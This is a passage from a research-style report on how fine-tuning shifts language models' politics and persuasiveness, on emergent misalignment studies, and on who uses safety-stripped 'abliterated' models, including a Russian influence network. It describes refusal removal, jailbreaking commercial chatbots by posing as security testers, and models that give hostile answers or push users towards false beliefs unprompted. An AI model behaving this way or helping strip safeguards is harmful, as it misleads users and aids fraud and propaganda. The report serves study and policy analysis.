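David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, has produced the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's stated opinions. In early 2023 Rozado fine-tuned an OpenAI model into RightWingGPT for less than $300. *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, which Rozado published the following year, gave 24 chat models 11 political questionnaires, ten times each. Most of the models' answers placed them left of centre. A few base models came out near the centre on average, but they often gave incoherent answers, so that result means little.

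Rozado then fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on text from left-leaning magazines and authors, one on text from right-leaning ones, and one on writing that tries to reconcile the two sides. On the questionnaires, each version moved to the part of the political spectrum Rozado had aimed for. The fine-tuning used a modest amount of text compared with the original training of such a model.

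An important strength of the design is that the models differ only in their fine-tuning and answer the same questions. But political questionnaires force a choice among fixed answers, and a model that leans left on one may still write balanced essays. Rozado did not measure whether the models refused fewer harmful requests or seemed convincing to readers. GPT-3.5 was a closed model, but there is no technical reason to expect an open-weight model to be harder to shift politically.

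Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, tested style instead. They trained a LoRA adapter for the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on comments and replies from 16 Reddit communities, some political and others centred on conspiracy theories or celebrities. They compared the model with and without the adapter, each time with and without a prompt that named the community and the post under discussion. Sixteen people then rated replies to ten comments, without knowing which replies came from a person.

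With both the adapter and the prompt, the model's replies scored 3.87 out of 5 for credibility, and real replies from Reddit scored 3.71. "Credibility" means how human a reply seems, not whether anyone believed it. There were 16 raters, and the paper reports no test of whether the difference could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the raters found the two about equally human.

Raters found the replies most provocative, at 4.03, when the model had the prompt but no adapter. Fine-tuning made the model more natural, but a prompt alone was enough to make it inflammatory. Pazzaglia and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned model matched the sentiment of the original discussions 78.9% of the time, up from 65.4%, and treat this as a measure of ideology. Sentiment is closer to tone than to ideology, since an angry socialist and an angry nationalist can score the same. The adapter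 was trained on communities with opposing views, so it was unlikely to give the model a single political position.

The paper's two descriptions of the training differ on the number of processors, passes through the data and several settings. The paper also lists the 7-billion-weight model as having 43.54 billion weights. The first digit is probably a typing error, because the stated size of the adapter implies about 3.54 billion, which is what some software reports for a compressed copy. These problems don't mean the ratings are wrong, but they make the experiment difficult to repeat.

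### Narrow training with broad effects

Rozado's models changed in the direction of their training. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's values in areas the training did not cover, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, February 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The training data included nothing about politics or ethics. The team then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly hostile or immoral. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others expressed admiration for leading Nazis. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

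A model trained on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not itself the cause. A model trained on the same flawed code, but in examples where the user said the flaws were for a computer security class, also stayed normal, so the apparent intention behind the answers mattered more than the flaws.

The altered model still refused most of a standard set of harmful requests. It complied with only about 4% of them, compared with about 65% for a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. That second model gave hardly any hostile answers to the open-ended questions. The experiment is unusually good evidence that values and refusals can change separately, and that measuring compliance does not replace testing a model's opinions.

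Open-weight models show the effect too. In the same study, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights gave hostile answers about 5% of the time. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, June 2025) reported a stronger effect in models trained on bad advice in a single field, such as medicine or finance. Up to 40% of these models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and nearly all their answers were still coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million weights, and a single rank-one adapter was enough to cause it in a larger model.

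OpenAI researchers offered an explanation that month in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a pattern of activity in an altered GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made the altered model behave better. On this account, a model trained on harmful answers learns what sort of character would give them, and then speaks as that character on other subjects. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

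In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that they had fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that matched Hitler's biography. Each detail was harmless, and none identified Hitler on its own. The model nevertheless adopted Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. Its stated values changed markedly, even though the fine-tuning data included none of his speeches. HitlerGPT's developers gave their model Hitler's own words, but nobody knows whether this changed its values.

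A version of the original study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported that GPT-4.1, a newer and more capable model, gave hostile answers to as many as half of the questions. The effect therefore persists in better models. But in most of these experiments the researchers chose questions because they bring out the problem, and many of the answers were still normal. The experiments also give no reason to think that every fine-tune on political text will make a model malicious. Training on a mainstream party's magazines, for example, need not lead a model to act like a villain. But someone who adapts a model to one cause cannot assume that its other opinions are unchanged, and should test whether they are.

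### How many ideological models exist

Nobody has published a census of ideological adapters or fine-tunes. The closest thing is Lin and colleagues' breakdown of the models in their census by the purpose uploaders declare. Its ten categories range from erotic fiction to medical advice, but none is for politics or religion. Their keyword search matched 238 models, about 2%, to hateful and insulting speech. That count could include models for insult comedy, and it would miss a model that promotes an extreme cause in polite language.

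Searching for "uncensored" models is a poor way to find ideological ones, because the maker of a partisan model may leave its refusals in place and describe it in the movement's own vocabulary. For example, three far-left models on Hugging Face are labelled "Tankie" by their makers, slang for a defender of authoritarian communist states. AI-RADAR, an Italian technology site, reports that the makers want to sharpen "ideological clarity" and suggest using the models to plan strikes and analyse imperialism. No independent test has established what opinions these models state, or whether they differ much from the models they were fine-tuned from.

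Usage figures are even scarcer. The best known is GPT-4chan's 1,400 downloads, which cover only the few days before Hugging Face blocked the model. R1-1776 has 2,167 likes, but likes indicate approval, not use. There are no comparable published figures for HitlerGPT, and FuehrerLLM may have no users.

Few such models are documented, and this may be partly because demand is low. Extremists can instead use general models whose safety training has been removed. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* reports one case of a leader recommending this. If a model refuses nothing, a short prompt can supply the ideology. But private fine-tunes would not appear on a model hub, so the small number of named models is only weak evidence that few people make them.

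## Fine-tuning for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether training can make a model more persuasive. It came out as a preprint in July 2025. *Science* published it in December, according to the press release *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025).

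### Measuring a change of opinion

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The preprint reports 76,977 participants. A summary of the journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports 42,357, so the higher figure probably counts some people more than once.

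Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Suppose the control group's average agreement with a statement is 50, and the people who talked to a model average 59. The effect is then 9 percentage points, which is the difference between the averages, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved 9 points, or a fifth may have moved 45 points while the rest stayed where they were.

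The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points.

### Why an adapter carries only part of the gain

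In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making open-weight models more persuasive. They used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion weights, which they had already trained for ordinary conversation. One method was to fine-tune the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

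The other method used a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift a person's opinion. The team built it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points on average. It raised the 8-billion-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version scored almost 12.

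An ordinary adapter can carry what a model learns by imitation, because it changes the weights of the model that writes the replies. The larger gain comes from choosing among a dozen replies, which an adapter cannot do alone. That also requires the reward model, software to connect it to the adapted model, and enough computing power to write a dozen versions of each reply. The reward model in the experiment was a version of GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release. Somebody could train and share an open-weight reward model, but good training data would be hard to get because it has to record how much each conversation changed someone's opinion.

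The press release blurs this distinction by quoting Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The small model matched one such system, but only when a large proprietary model chose its words.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not explain why imitation had so little effect. One possible reason is that many of the most successful conversations were with people who were easy to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful from copying a conversation that succeeded for that reason. A reward model can also learn from conversations that failed.

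### Accuracy and lasting effects

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Across prompts, each extra claim in a conversation went with a gain of about 0.3 points. Many of the claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts to argue, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

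Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that whatever made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the open-weight models, only the reward model reduced accuracy, and the loss was small. It lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised that share by 4.9 points. An adapter trained with this fine-tuning would therefore have made a model somewhat more accurate but hardly more persuasive.

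Persuasion does not seem to depend on false claims. When the team told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a newer chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier experiments. It still changed people's opinions, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. This result covers one model at one point in time, so it does not refute the earlier finding.

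A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. At that rate, a 9-point shift would shrink to between 3 and 4 points. The researchers published no similar follow-up for the open-weight models they had trained to persuade, so it is unknown whether the extra points from the reward model last as long.

### Experiments that found larger gains from training

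*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) contradicts the finding that imitation adds almost nothing. The researchers started with an "abliterated" version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, meaning one with its refusal direction removed. The model still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained an adapter on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, which overcame the refusals. They then trained the model on a public collection of persuasive arguments from Anthropic, and finally on pairs of arguments, to make it favour the one that had moved readers more.

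The team recruited 835 adults in the United States. Each read texts on ten issues, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each text. All the texts except the neutral ones were tailored to the reader.

| Source of the texts | Participants | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
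| Same model after training on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| Same model after training on pairs of arguments as well | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change by 73%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The absolute gain was small, about 2 points out of 100 if the rating scale ran from 1 to 5, as the study's scale for political orientation did. The last stage made no clear difference.

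The comparison has a serious gap because no participant read texts by the original Llama model. Training on conspiracy websites may have made the model worse at arguing, in which case some of the later gain only repaired that damage. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, compared their fine-tuned models with ones that could already hold a competent conversation. It is also odd that GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, since a single 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 7 points in the UK experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, an oversight they regret. Their result suggests that an adapter can make a model's writing somewhat more persuasive, but it is weak evidence about conversations.

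Other researchers have trained models on an audience's choices, which puts some of the benefit of a reward model into the weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained adapters for two open-weight models with 8 billion weights each. The models wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini. Training moved each model towards the versions the audience preferred. The trained models' campaign statements beat those of the original models between 52% and 55% of the time.

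El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Participants chose between two product descriptions, so the result does not measure any change in political views.

The training also made most kinds of misleading or harmful content more common. For example, disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4% of the Llama model's campaign statements. The largest figure in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of the Qwen model's social media posts, while disinformation in the Llama model's posts fell.

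The largest gains come from experiments in which the listeners are also models. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights to persuade simulated people to make decisions about matters such as health, money and work. After every turn, the training program measured how likely the listener model was to answer yes to three questions, including whether it had become more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader for any increase. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models that were prompted rather than trained for the task.

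The trained model also did well against two listener models it had not been trained against, so what it learned was not specific to one listener. It typically began with questions about the listener's concerns, then moved on to concrete plans and asked for a commitment, as a human salesperson might. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the skill works on people. A language model has no money to lose and no friends to answer to, and may be far easier to persuade than a person.

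Training can also make a model more inclined to persuade, whether or not it does so well. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained an adapter for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on only the truthful arguments from the same Anthropic collection, all on harmless subjects. They then gave the original and altered models claims that a simulated user doubted, with no instruction to persuade. The original model argued for conspiracy theories in 23% of cases and the altered one in 59%. For claims that nearly everyone would find abhorrent, the rate rose only from 0 to 4%. Someone who downloads an adapter advertised as improving marketing copy could therefore get a model that pushes its users towards false beliefs without being asked.

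Prompting a stronger model is a simpler way to persuade people than training one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared leading commercial models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models, given only instructions to argue from information, moved them by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. In a follow-up experiment, a model's lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length.

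A total of about 13 points is well above the 9 that the small Llama model reached with a reward model, although the two studies used different issues. A small open-weight model therefore appeals to a propagandist for reasons other than persuasiveness. It costs little to run, nobody can cut off access to it, and a safety-stripped version will usually write campaign material on request.

### CopyCop

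A Russian influence network appears to have used small models for these reasons. Recorded Future, an American company that tracks online threats, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (September 2025) that the network had created at least 300 websites that year, most of them posing as news outlets, to weaken Western support for Ukraine. The company judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence.

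Several pieces of evidence suggest that the network runs its own models. Some of its articles mistakenly include remarks from a model, including one that gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. At a public discussion in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that no available model was good at amplifying Russian news, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. A French television interview showed one of his programs using Ollama to run a model, and he told French media that the network did not rely on commercial services. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that Russian military intelligence was paying for his AI servers.

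Recorded Future considers it "very likely" that the network runs uncensored models on its own servers, which means a probability of 80% to 95% under the US intelligence standard the company follows. It is less sure which models they are. In its key findings, it describes two safety-stripped versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as "likely" in use (55% to 80%), but in the detailed section it says only that one of the two is "potentially" in use.

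That weaker wording fits the evidence better. The analysts picked the two models because they were the most popular uncensored versions and because the underlying model's knowledge ends in March 2023, close to the date in the leftover remark. But the analysts acknowledge that models often give the wrong cut-off date, and a model's popularity is weak evidence that a particular operator chose it. The analysts also call the underlying model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others.

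There is no sign that CopyCop has a model trained to persuade. Dougan said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models on the government's view of events. Recorded Future does not show that this training took place. Even if it did, the model would have learned to sound like TASS rather than learned what changes readers' minds.

The models are mainly used to rewrite real news stories for the fake sites, often with a pro-Russian slant. The results are rather poor, and some articles include a reply from the model that the text it received is unclear and more context is needed. Recorded Future attributes this partly to the removal of safety training, which can make a model worse at following instructions. That is plausible, but small models with intact safety training make such mistakes too, and the company did not compare the two kinds of model.

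The rewritten articles are mostly background that makes a site look like a working newspaper. People plan the stories that attract an audience, such as false accusations against politicians supported by forged documents, fake whistleblowers or deepfake videos. Pro-Russian influencers then spread these stories on social media. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried such stories or been mentioned on social media, and the rest only republished news.

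The division of labour has exceptions. AI also helps make the deepfakes, and at least one "exclusive" about Russian plans to attack Ukrainian cities still contained a model's notes on how it had rewritten the text. Recorded Future says the planned stories regularly attract a lot of genuine engagement, but it doesn't break down readership by type of article, and it didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

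### Volume and persuasive force

CopyCop uses its models to produce a large volume of text, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasive force, the effect on each participant. An influence campaign's total effect depends on this force and on how many people it reaches. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on force. For example, a message that moves a million readers by half a point each produces 500,000 points of total change, while conversations that move 10,000 people by 9 points each produce 90,000.

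A model can write thousands of articles overnight, but that does not guarantee anyone will read them, as CopyCop's 29 unnoticed sites show. Attracting people to conversations is harder still. Participants in the UK experiments were paid, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot. A large volume of articles may also be useful without human readers. Dougan has openly said he wants to influence what other AI models learn, and pro-Russian articles produced in bulk could end up in those models' training data or search results.

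Researchers trained the documented persuasion adapters for their own experiments. None of these studies tested a persuasion adapter that someone else had built and shared on a hub. Censuses of safety-stripped models could miss such an adapter if it still refused harmful requests, just as they could miss an ideological model. If its maker advertised it as a tool for sales or fundraising, its page might look like that of any ordinary model for business use.

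## Who uses safety-stripped models

Conversations with a model on a private computer stay there unless the owner shares them or the police seize the machine. Researchers have therefore studied use indirectly, through published code, websites that offer access to stripped models, criminal forums and individual incidents. These sources all overrepresent people who advertise what they do.

Internet scans for exposed servers give another partial view. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but owners can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scans found 175,108 open servers in 130 countries. At least 201 of them, about 0.1%, gave their model a standard set of instructions to drop its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the instructions were visible to the researchers on only some servers. The figure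 doesn't count stripped models in use, because instructions don't change a model's weights and a stripped model may not need them. In a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis, a researcher at SentinelOne, the security company behind the scans, described the use of such servers as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal".

### Applications on GitHub

The largest body of evidence is public code. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia and colleagues identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. The rest included coding tools, sexual role-play and story writing.

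The team classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malicious software or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The team classed none as harmless, so even a program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous.

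Lin and colleagues had found a much lower share of malicious applications in 2025.

| | Lin and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms | Names of uncensored models | Names of models, words describing applications, topic tags |
| Repositories the search found | 1,045 | 44,705 |
| Applications identified | 229 | 1,643 |
| Who classified them | Two security professionals | An AI classifier, with no human check |
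| Classed as malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |

All 14 malicious applications that Lin and colleagues found were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and they counted HitlerGPT in this group. Garcia and colleagues found a similar share of sexual role-play and storytelling applications (92 of 1,643, or 5.6%), so the gap between the two studies comes mostly from hacking tools and other applications that Lin and colleagues either did not find or did not consider malicious.

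The search methods probably explain part of this. A search for words that describe an application can find a hacking tool whose page never names a model on Lin and colleagues' list. That list also included ordinary base models such as Mistral 7B, which developers build into many kinds of harmless software, and counting those applications lowers the percentage that are malicious.

Classifying applications also requires judgement, particularly for security software. The same program can be used to test a company's network with permission or to attack it. A human reviewer may accept the developer's statement that a tool is for authorised testing, while an AI classifier may flag it because its name contains the word "hacker". Many of the applications that Garcia and colleagues found are also newer, so the mix may have changed. Only reclassifying the same applications under one definition could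 show how much each of these differences matters.

Neither percentage is a share of users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, and a star is only a bookmark. One developer's hacking assistant had 201 stars, and their malware generator had 25. Many of the other projects may have no users apart from their makers. But 110 of the applications connect to the messaging service Telegram, where one person's bot can serve many people who don't know how to run a model.

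### Growth followed ease of installation

Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool for removing refusals appeared and the number of stripped models jumped. Garcia and colleagues instead link the increase to improvements in Ollama, which can download and start a model with one command.

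Most developers seem to choose a stripped model that is easy to install and give little attention to the thousands of others. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. One family of stripped models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's catalogue includes it.

The timing suggests that Ollama caused the growth but doesn't prove it. AI coding assistants were also making small applications much quicker to write in 2025, and the team did not compare the growth with that of applications built on ordinary models. The growth does show that the number of models on a hub is a poor guide to how many people are building with them.

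### Websites are mostly for sexual role-play

Websites make these models available to people who would never install one. Among 853 AI services listed in seven online directories, Lin and colleagues found 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text. They checked the sites' settings, user discussions and network traffic, and identified underlying models for 65 sites. Of those, 52 used at least one model from their census.

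Of the 52 sites, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories. Some offered more than one. The sample favours sexual role-play, because two of the seven directories listed only sexual chatbots and the team included everything on them. On GitHub, Garcia and colleagues counted more security tools (257) than sexual applications (92). GitHub is where programmers publish code, and people who want an erotic chatbot mostly want a finished service.

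Lin and colleagues call 43 of the 52 sites malicious, but that count includes sites for sexual role-play and stories, which are legal for adults in many countries. However, earlier reporting found role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse on the site that the team studied most closely. The site bans such prompts and has begun removing them, but some users have disguised theirs to get around the ban.

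That site had over 14,000 active users, according to figures from its discussion server, and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The researchers found 183 accounts that said they had paid since September 2023. This is a minimum, because most customers have no reason to announce a payment. About 70% of the 52 sites charged for access in some form, and roughly half used models whose licences forbid commercial use.

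About 71% of the 52 sites also offered ordinary models, including GPT-4o, so a site's use of a stripped model doesn't mean that every customer chose one. The site with 14,000 users gave its higher-paying subscribers access to GPT-4, so its customers evidently valued a more capable model, even one with safety training.

### Criminal forums

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums, Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums, and found 32 listings about models in their census. Twenty promoted applications for purposes such as sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. In the rest, experienced users recommended models or explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale.

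The search found only thirty-two listings across three large forums, but it relied on the names of known models and would have missed sellers who concealed which model a service used. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that members of BreachForums and XSS have since moved to smaller, invitation-only communities, where researchers will find it harder to repeat the count.

Sellers' descriptions of their chatbots are unreliable. One subscription chatbot promises cybercriminals "no filters, no guardrails", but Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports that it resells jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's commercial model. The operators hadn't altered any weights. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that another service ran on commercial models, though its makers claimed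 to have built their own. The number of criminal chatbots therefore doesn't show how many stripped models criminals use.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a busy trade in access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Forum members also shared a free security-testing assistant that runs a model locally, so there is some interest in private tools. Others doubted AI was much use, or worried that it would take work from people who write malware by hand. The Sophos researchers did not check whether the advertised tools work.

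### Reported incidents

The NPR story published by WYSU in May 2026 includes two of the most direct reports of criminal or terrorist interest in these models. In the first, a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found the post. No public evidence identifies the model, shows its answers or confirms that the person used one. The post is very weak evidence of a plot, though it is reasonable evidence that some Islamic State supporters know about such tools.

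The second report comes from Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety. On a cybercrime forum, someone asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another member recommended the automated tool for removing refusals. It is unknown whether the person who asked followed the advice or called anyone.

Rinaldo Nazzaro, who founded the neo-Nazi group The Base, recommended an uncensored model to followers on Gab and Telegram. He told them not to use it for crimes, apparently as a joke. According to 404 Media, the posts attracted little engagement and there was no evidence of what followers had done with the model, if anything. Nazzaro also wrote that the model was not a chatbot and could not hold a conversation, which could describe a base model that had no safety training to remove.

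Neves (2026) reports in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that Islamic State supporters have since asked one another for advice on "dark" language models. That label covers jailbroken commercial services as well as safety-stripped models, so it is unclear which kind they wanted.

No publicly documented case from 2026 appears to show that a safety-stripped language model contributed to an attack, a fraud or a break-in. The closest to an established harmful user is CopyCop, the Russian influence network that very likely runs such models. Two other cases could conceivably involve one. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals planning a mass attack had a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The group had high confidence that an AI model had helped develop the exploit. Google did not believe the model was its own Gemini, but did not identify it. In July,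 the security company Sysdig described what it considers the first ransomware operation that a language model carried out from start to finish. Neither case proves that anyone had removed a model's safety training, because criminals have also talked commercial models into helping them.

### Documented harm from ordinary chatbots

The record of harm involving ordinary commercial chatbots is much longer than the record for safety-stripped models. In February 2026 it emerged that a small group of hackers had used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. They got past the safeguards by posing as security testers, and researchers judged them relatively unskilled, according to Neves.

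Terrorist groups have also used commercial services. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram, mostly conducted in 2023 and 2024. The interviewees said that both factions of the Nigerian group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for purposes including planning attacks and troubleshooting weapons. They described jailbreaks, misleading prompts and multiple accounts. The summary mentions no safety-stripped models.

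Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, examined plots in which people used commercial AI tools and found a marked increase that year. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, counts more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say how many of the tools were stripped models, and the death count covers all deaths in the attacks, including any that would have happened without AI.

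Some cases remain allegations. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. In its *Incident 1625*, French investigators accuse a man of using ChatGPT to research bombs for an attack in Paris. He denies planning an attack and says he was curious.

Commercial chatbots are easier to use than a private model and usually more capable, and their safeguards often fail. Hadley reports a test of 27 models, two of them stripped, using nearly 2,500 single requests related to terrorism and no jailbreaks. About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary web search. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Overall compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research. Many people with harmful aims can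 therefore get what they want by lying to an ordinary chatbot about their purpose.

The comparison is lopsided, however, because harm involving commercial services is much easier to detect. Google's analysts see criminals misusing Gemini because Google runs it. If someone planned the same crime with a private model, investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

Some evidence also points to a shift towards private use. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* says that individual criminals increasingly ran open-source AI tools on their own machines in the first half of 2026. This is weaker evidence than a confirmed case, because Flashpoint sells intelligence about such threats and an open-source tool need not contain a stripped model. But Hadley points out that arrests reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and the tool that made removing refusals easy came out only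 in November 2025. The absence of cases is therefore fairly good evidence that stripped models were not terrorists' or criminals' main AI tools before then, but much weaker evidence about 2026.

Hadley also argues that stripped models suit terrorists unusually well, since terrorists tend to favour technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. A private model needs no account, and no provider can withdraw it. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to use stripped models more, though Boko Haram's reliance on commercial services suggests that convenience and quality have so far mattered more than secrecy.

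### Legitimate uses

Security testing is the clearest legitimate use. To check that a fix works, a defender may need to reproduce the attack it is meant to stop, and a model can't distinguish the defender from an attacker from the request alone. Hadley's results suggest that many safeguards rely heavily on a user's stated purpose, so they can block an honest professional who describes the task bluntly and help a criminal who claims to be a researcher.

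Companies now sell stripped models openly. In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, Wright (2026) reports on one such launch in October, in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Both the defenders repairing those sites and the criminals trying to break into them could use the product. Such a service can at least keep records of its customers, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

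Researchers use stripped models to study how refusals work and what a model could do without them. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told NPR that stripped models can also help catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research consortium NCITE, said police might use one to simulate possible attacks.

Fiction is probably a much more common use, judging by the websites and the many models whose makers advertise role-play. A novelist may want a convincing murderer or a sex scene, and commercial models sometimes refuse to write these or tone them down. Other users want answers on subjects that a model avoids for political reasons, as R1 did with Tiananmen Square. The developers of the document-processing programs on GitHub may also have wanted to avoid refusals, for example when a lawyer needs a summary of a violent court file, or they may simply have picked a model that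 was easy to install.

Nobody has measured how many of these users need a stripped model. Privacy, low cost and control over data are good reasons to run an open-weight model, but a model with its refusals intact offers all three. A security tester or novelist can often get help from an ordinary model by explaining the context. The case for removing refusals is strongest when explaining doesn't work, or when the user can't risk a refusal in the middle of a job.

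### The argument for unrestricted models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool for removing refusals, defends it on broader grounds. Weidmann told NPR that an AI model processes and retrieves information much as a search engine does, and that criminals use models because models are tools. Weidmann also objects that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, creating "a stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann's third argument is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their position permanently.

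The comparison with a search engine is the weakest of these. In Hadley's test, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what equivalent web searches found. Nine gave accurate information that someone could act on. A model can also encourage its user, which a list of search results doesn't do. Hunter described stripped models responding to a request about a bomb with cheerful praise, and worried about the effect on a person with no other company.

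The objection to a few companies setting the rules is harder to dismiss. Users had no say in R1's political refusals or in the AI companies' bans on campaigning. But an objection to particular refusals supports removing only those refusals. The usual technique suppresses nearly all refusals, including those that protect people other than the user, so a person who wants franker political answers also gets a model that will help commit fraud.

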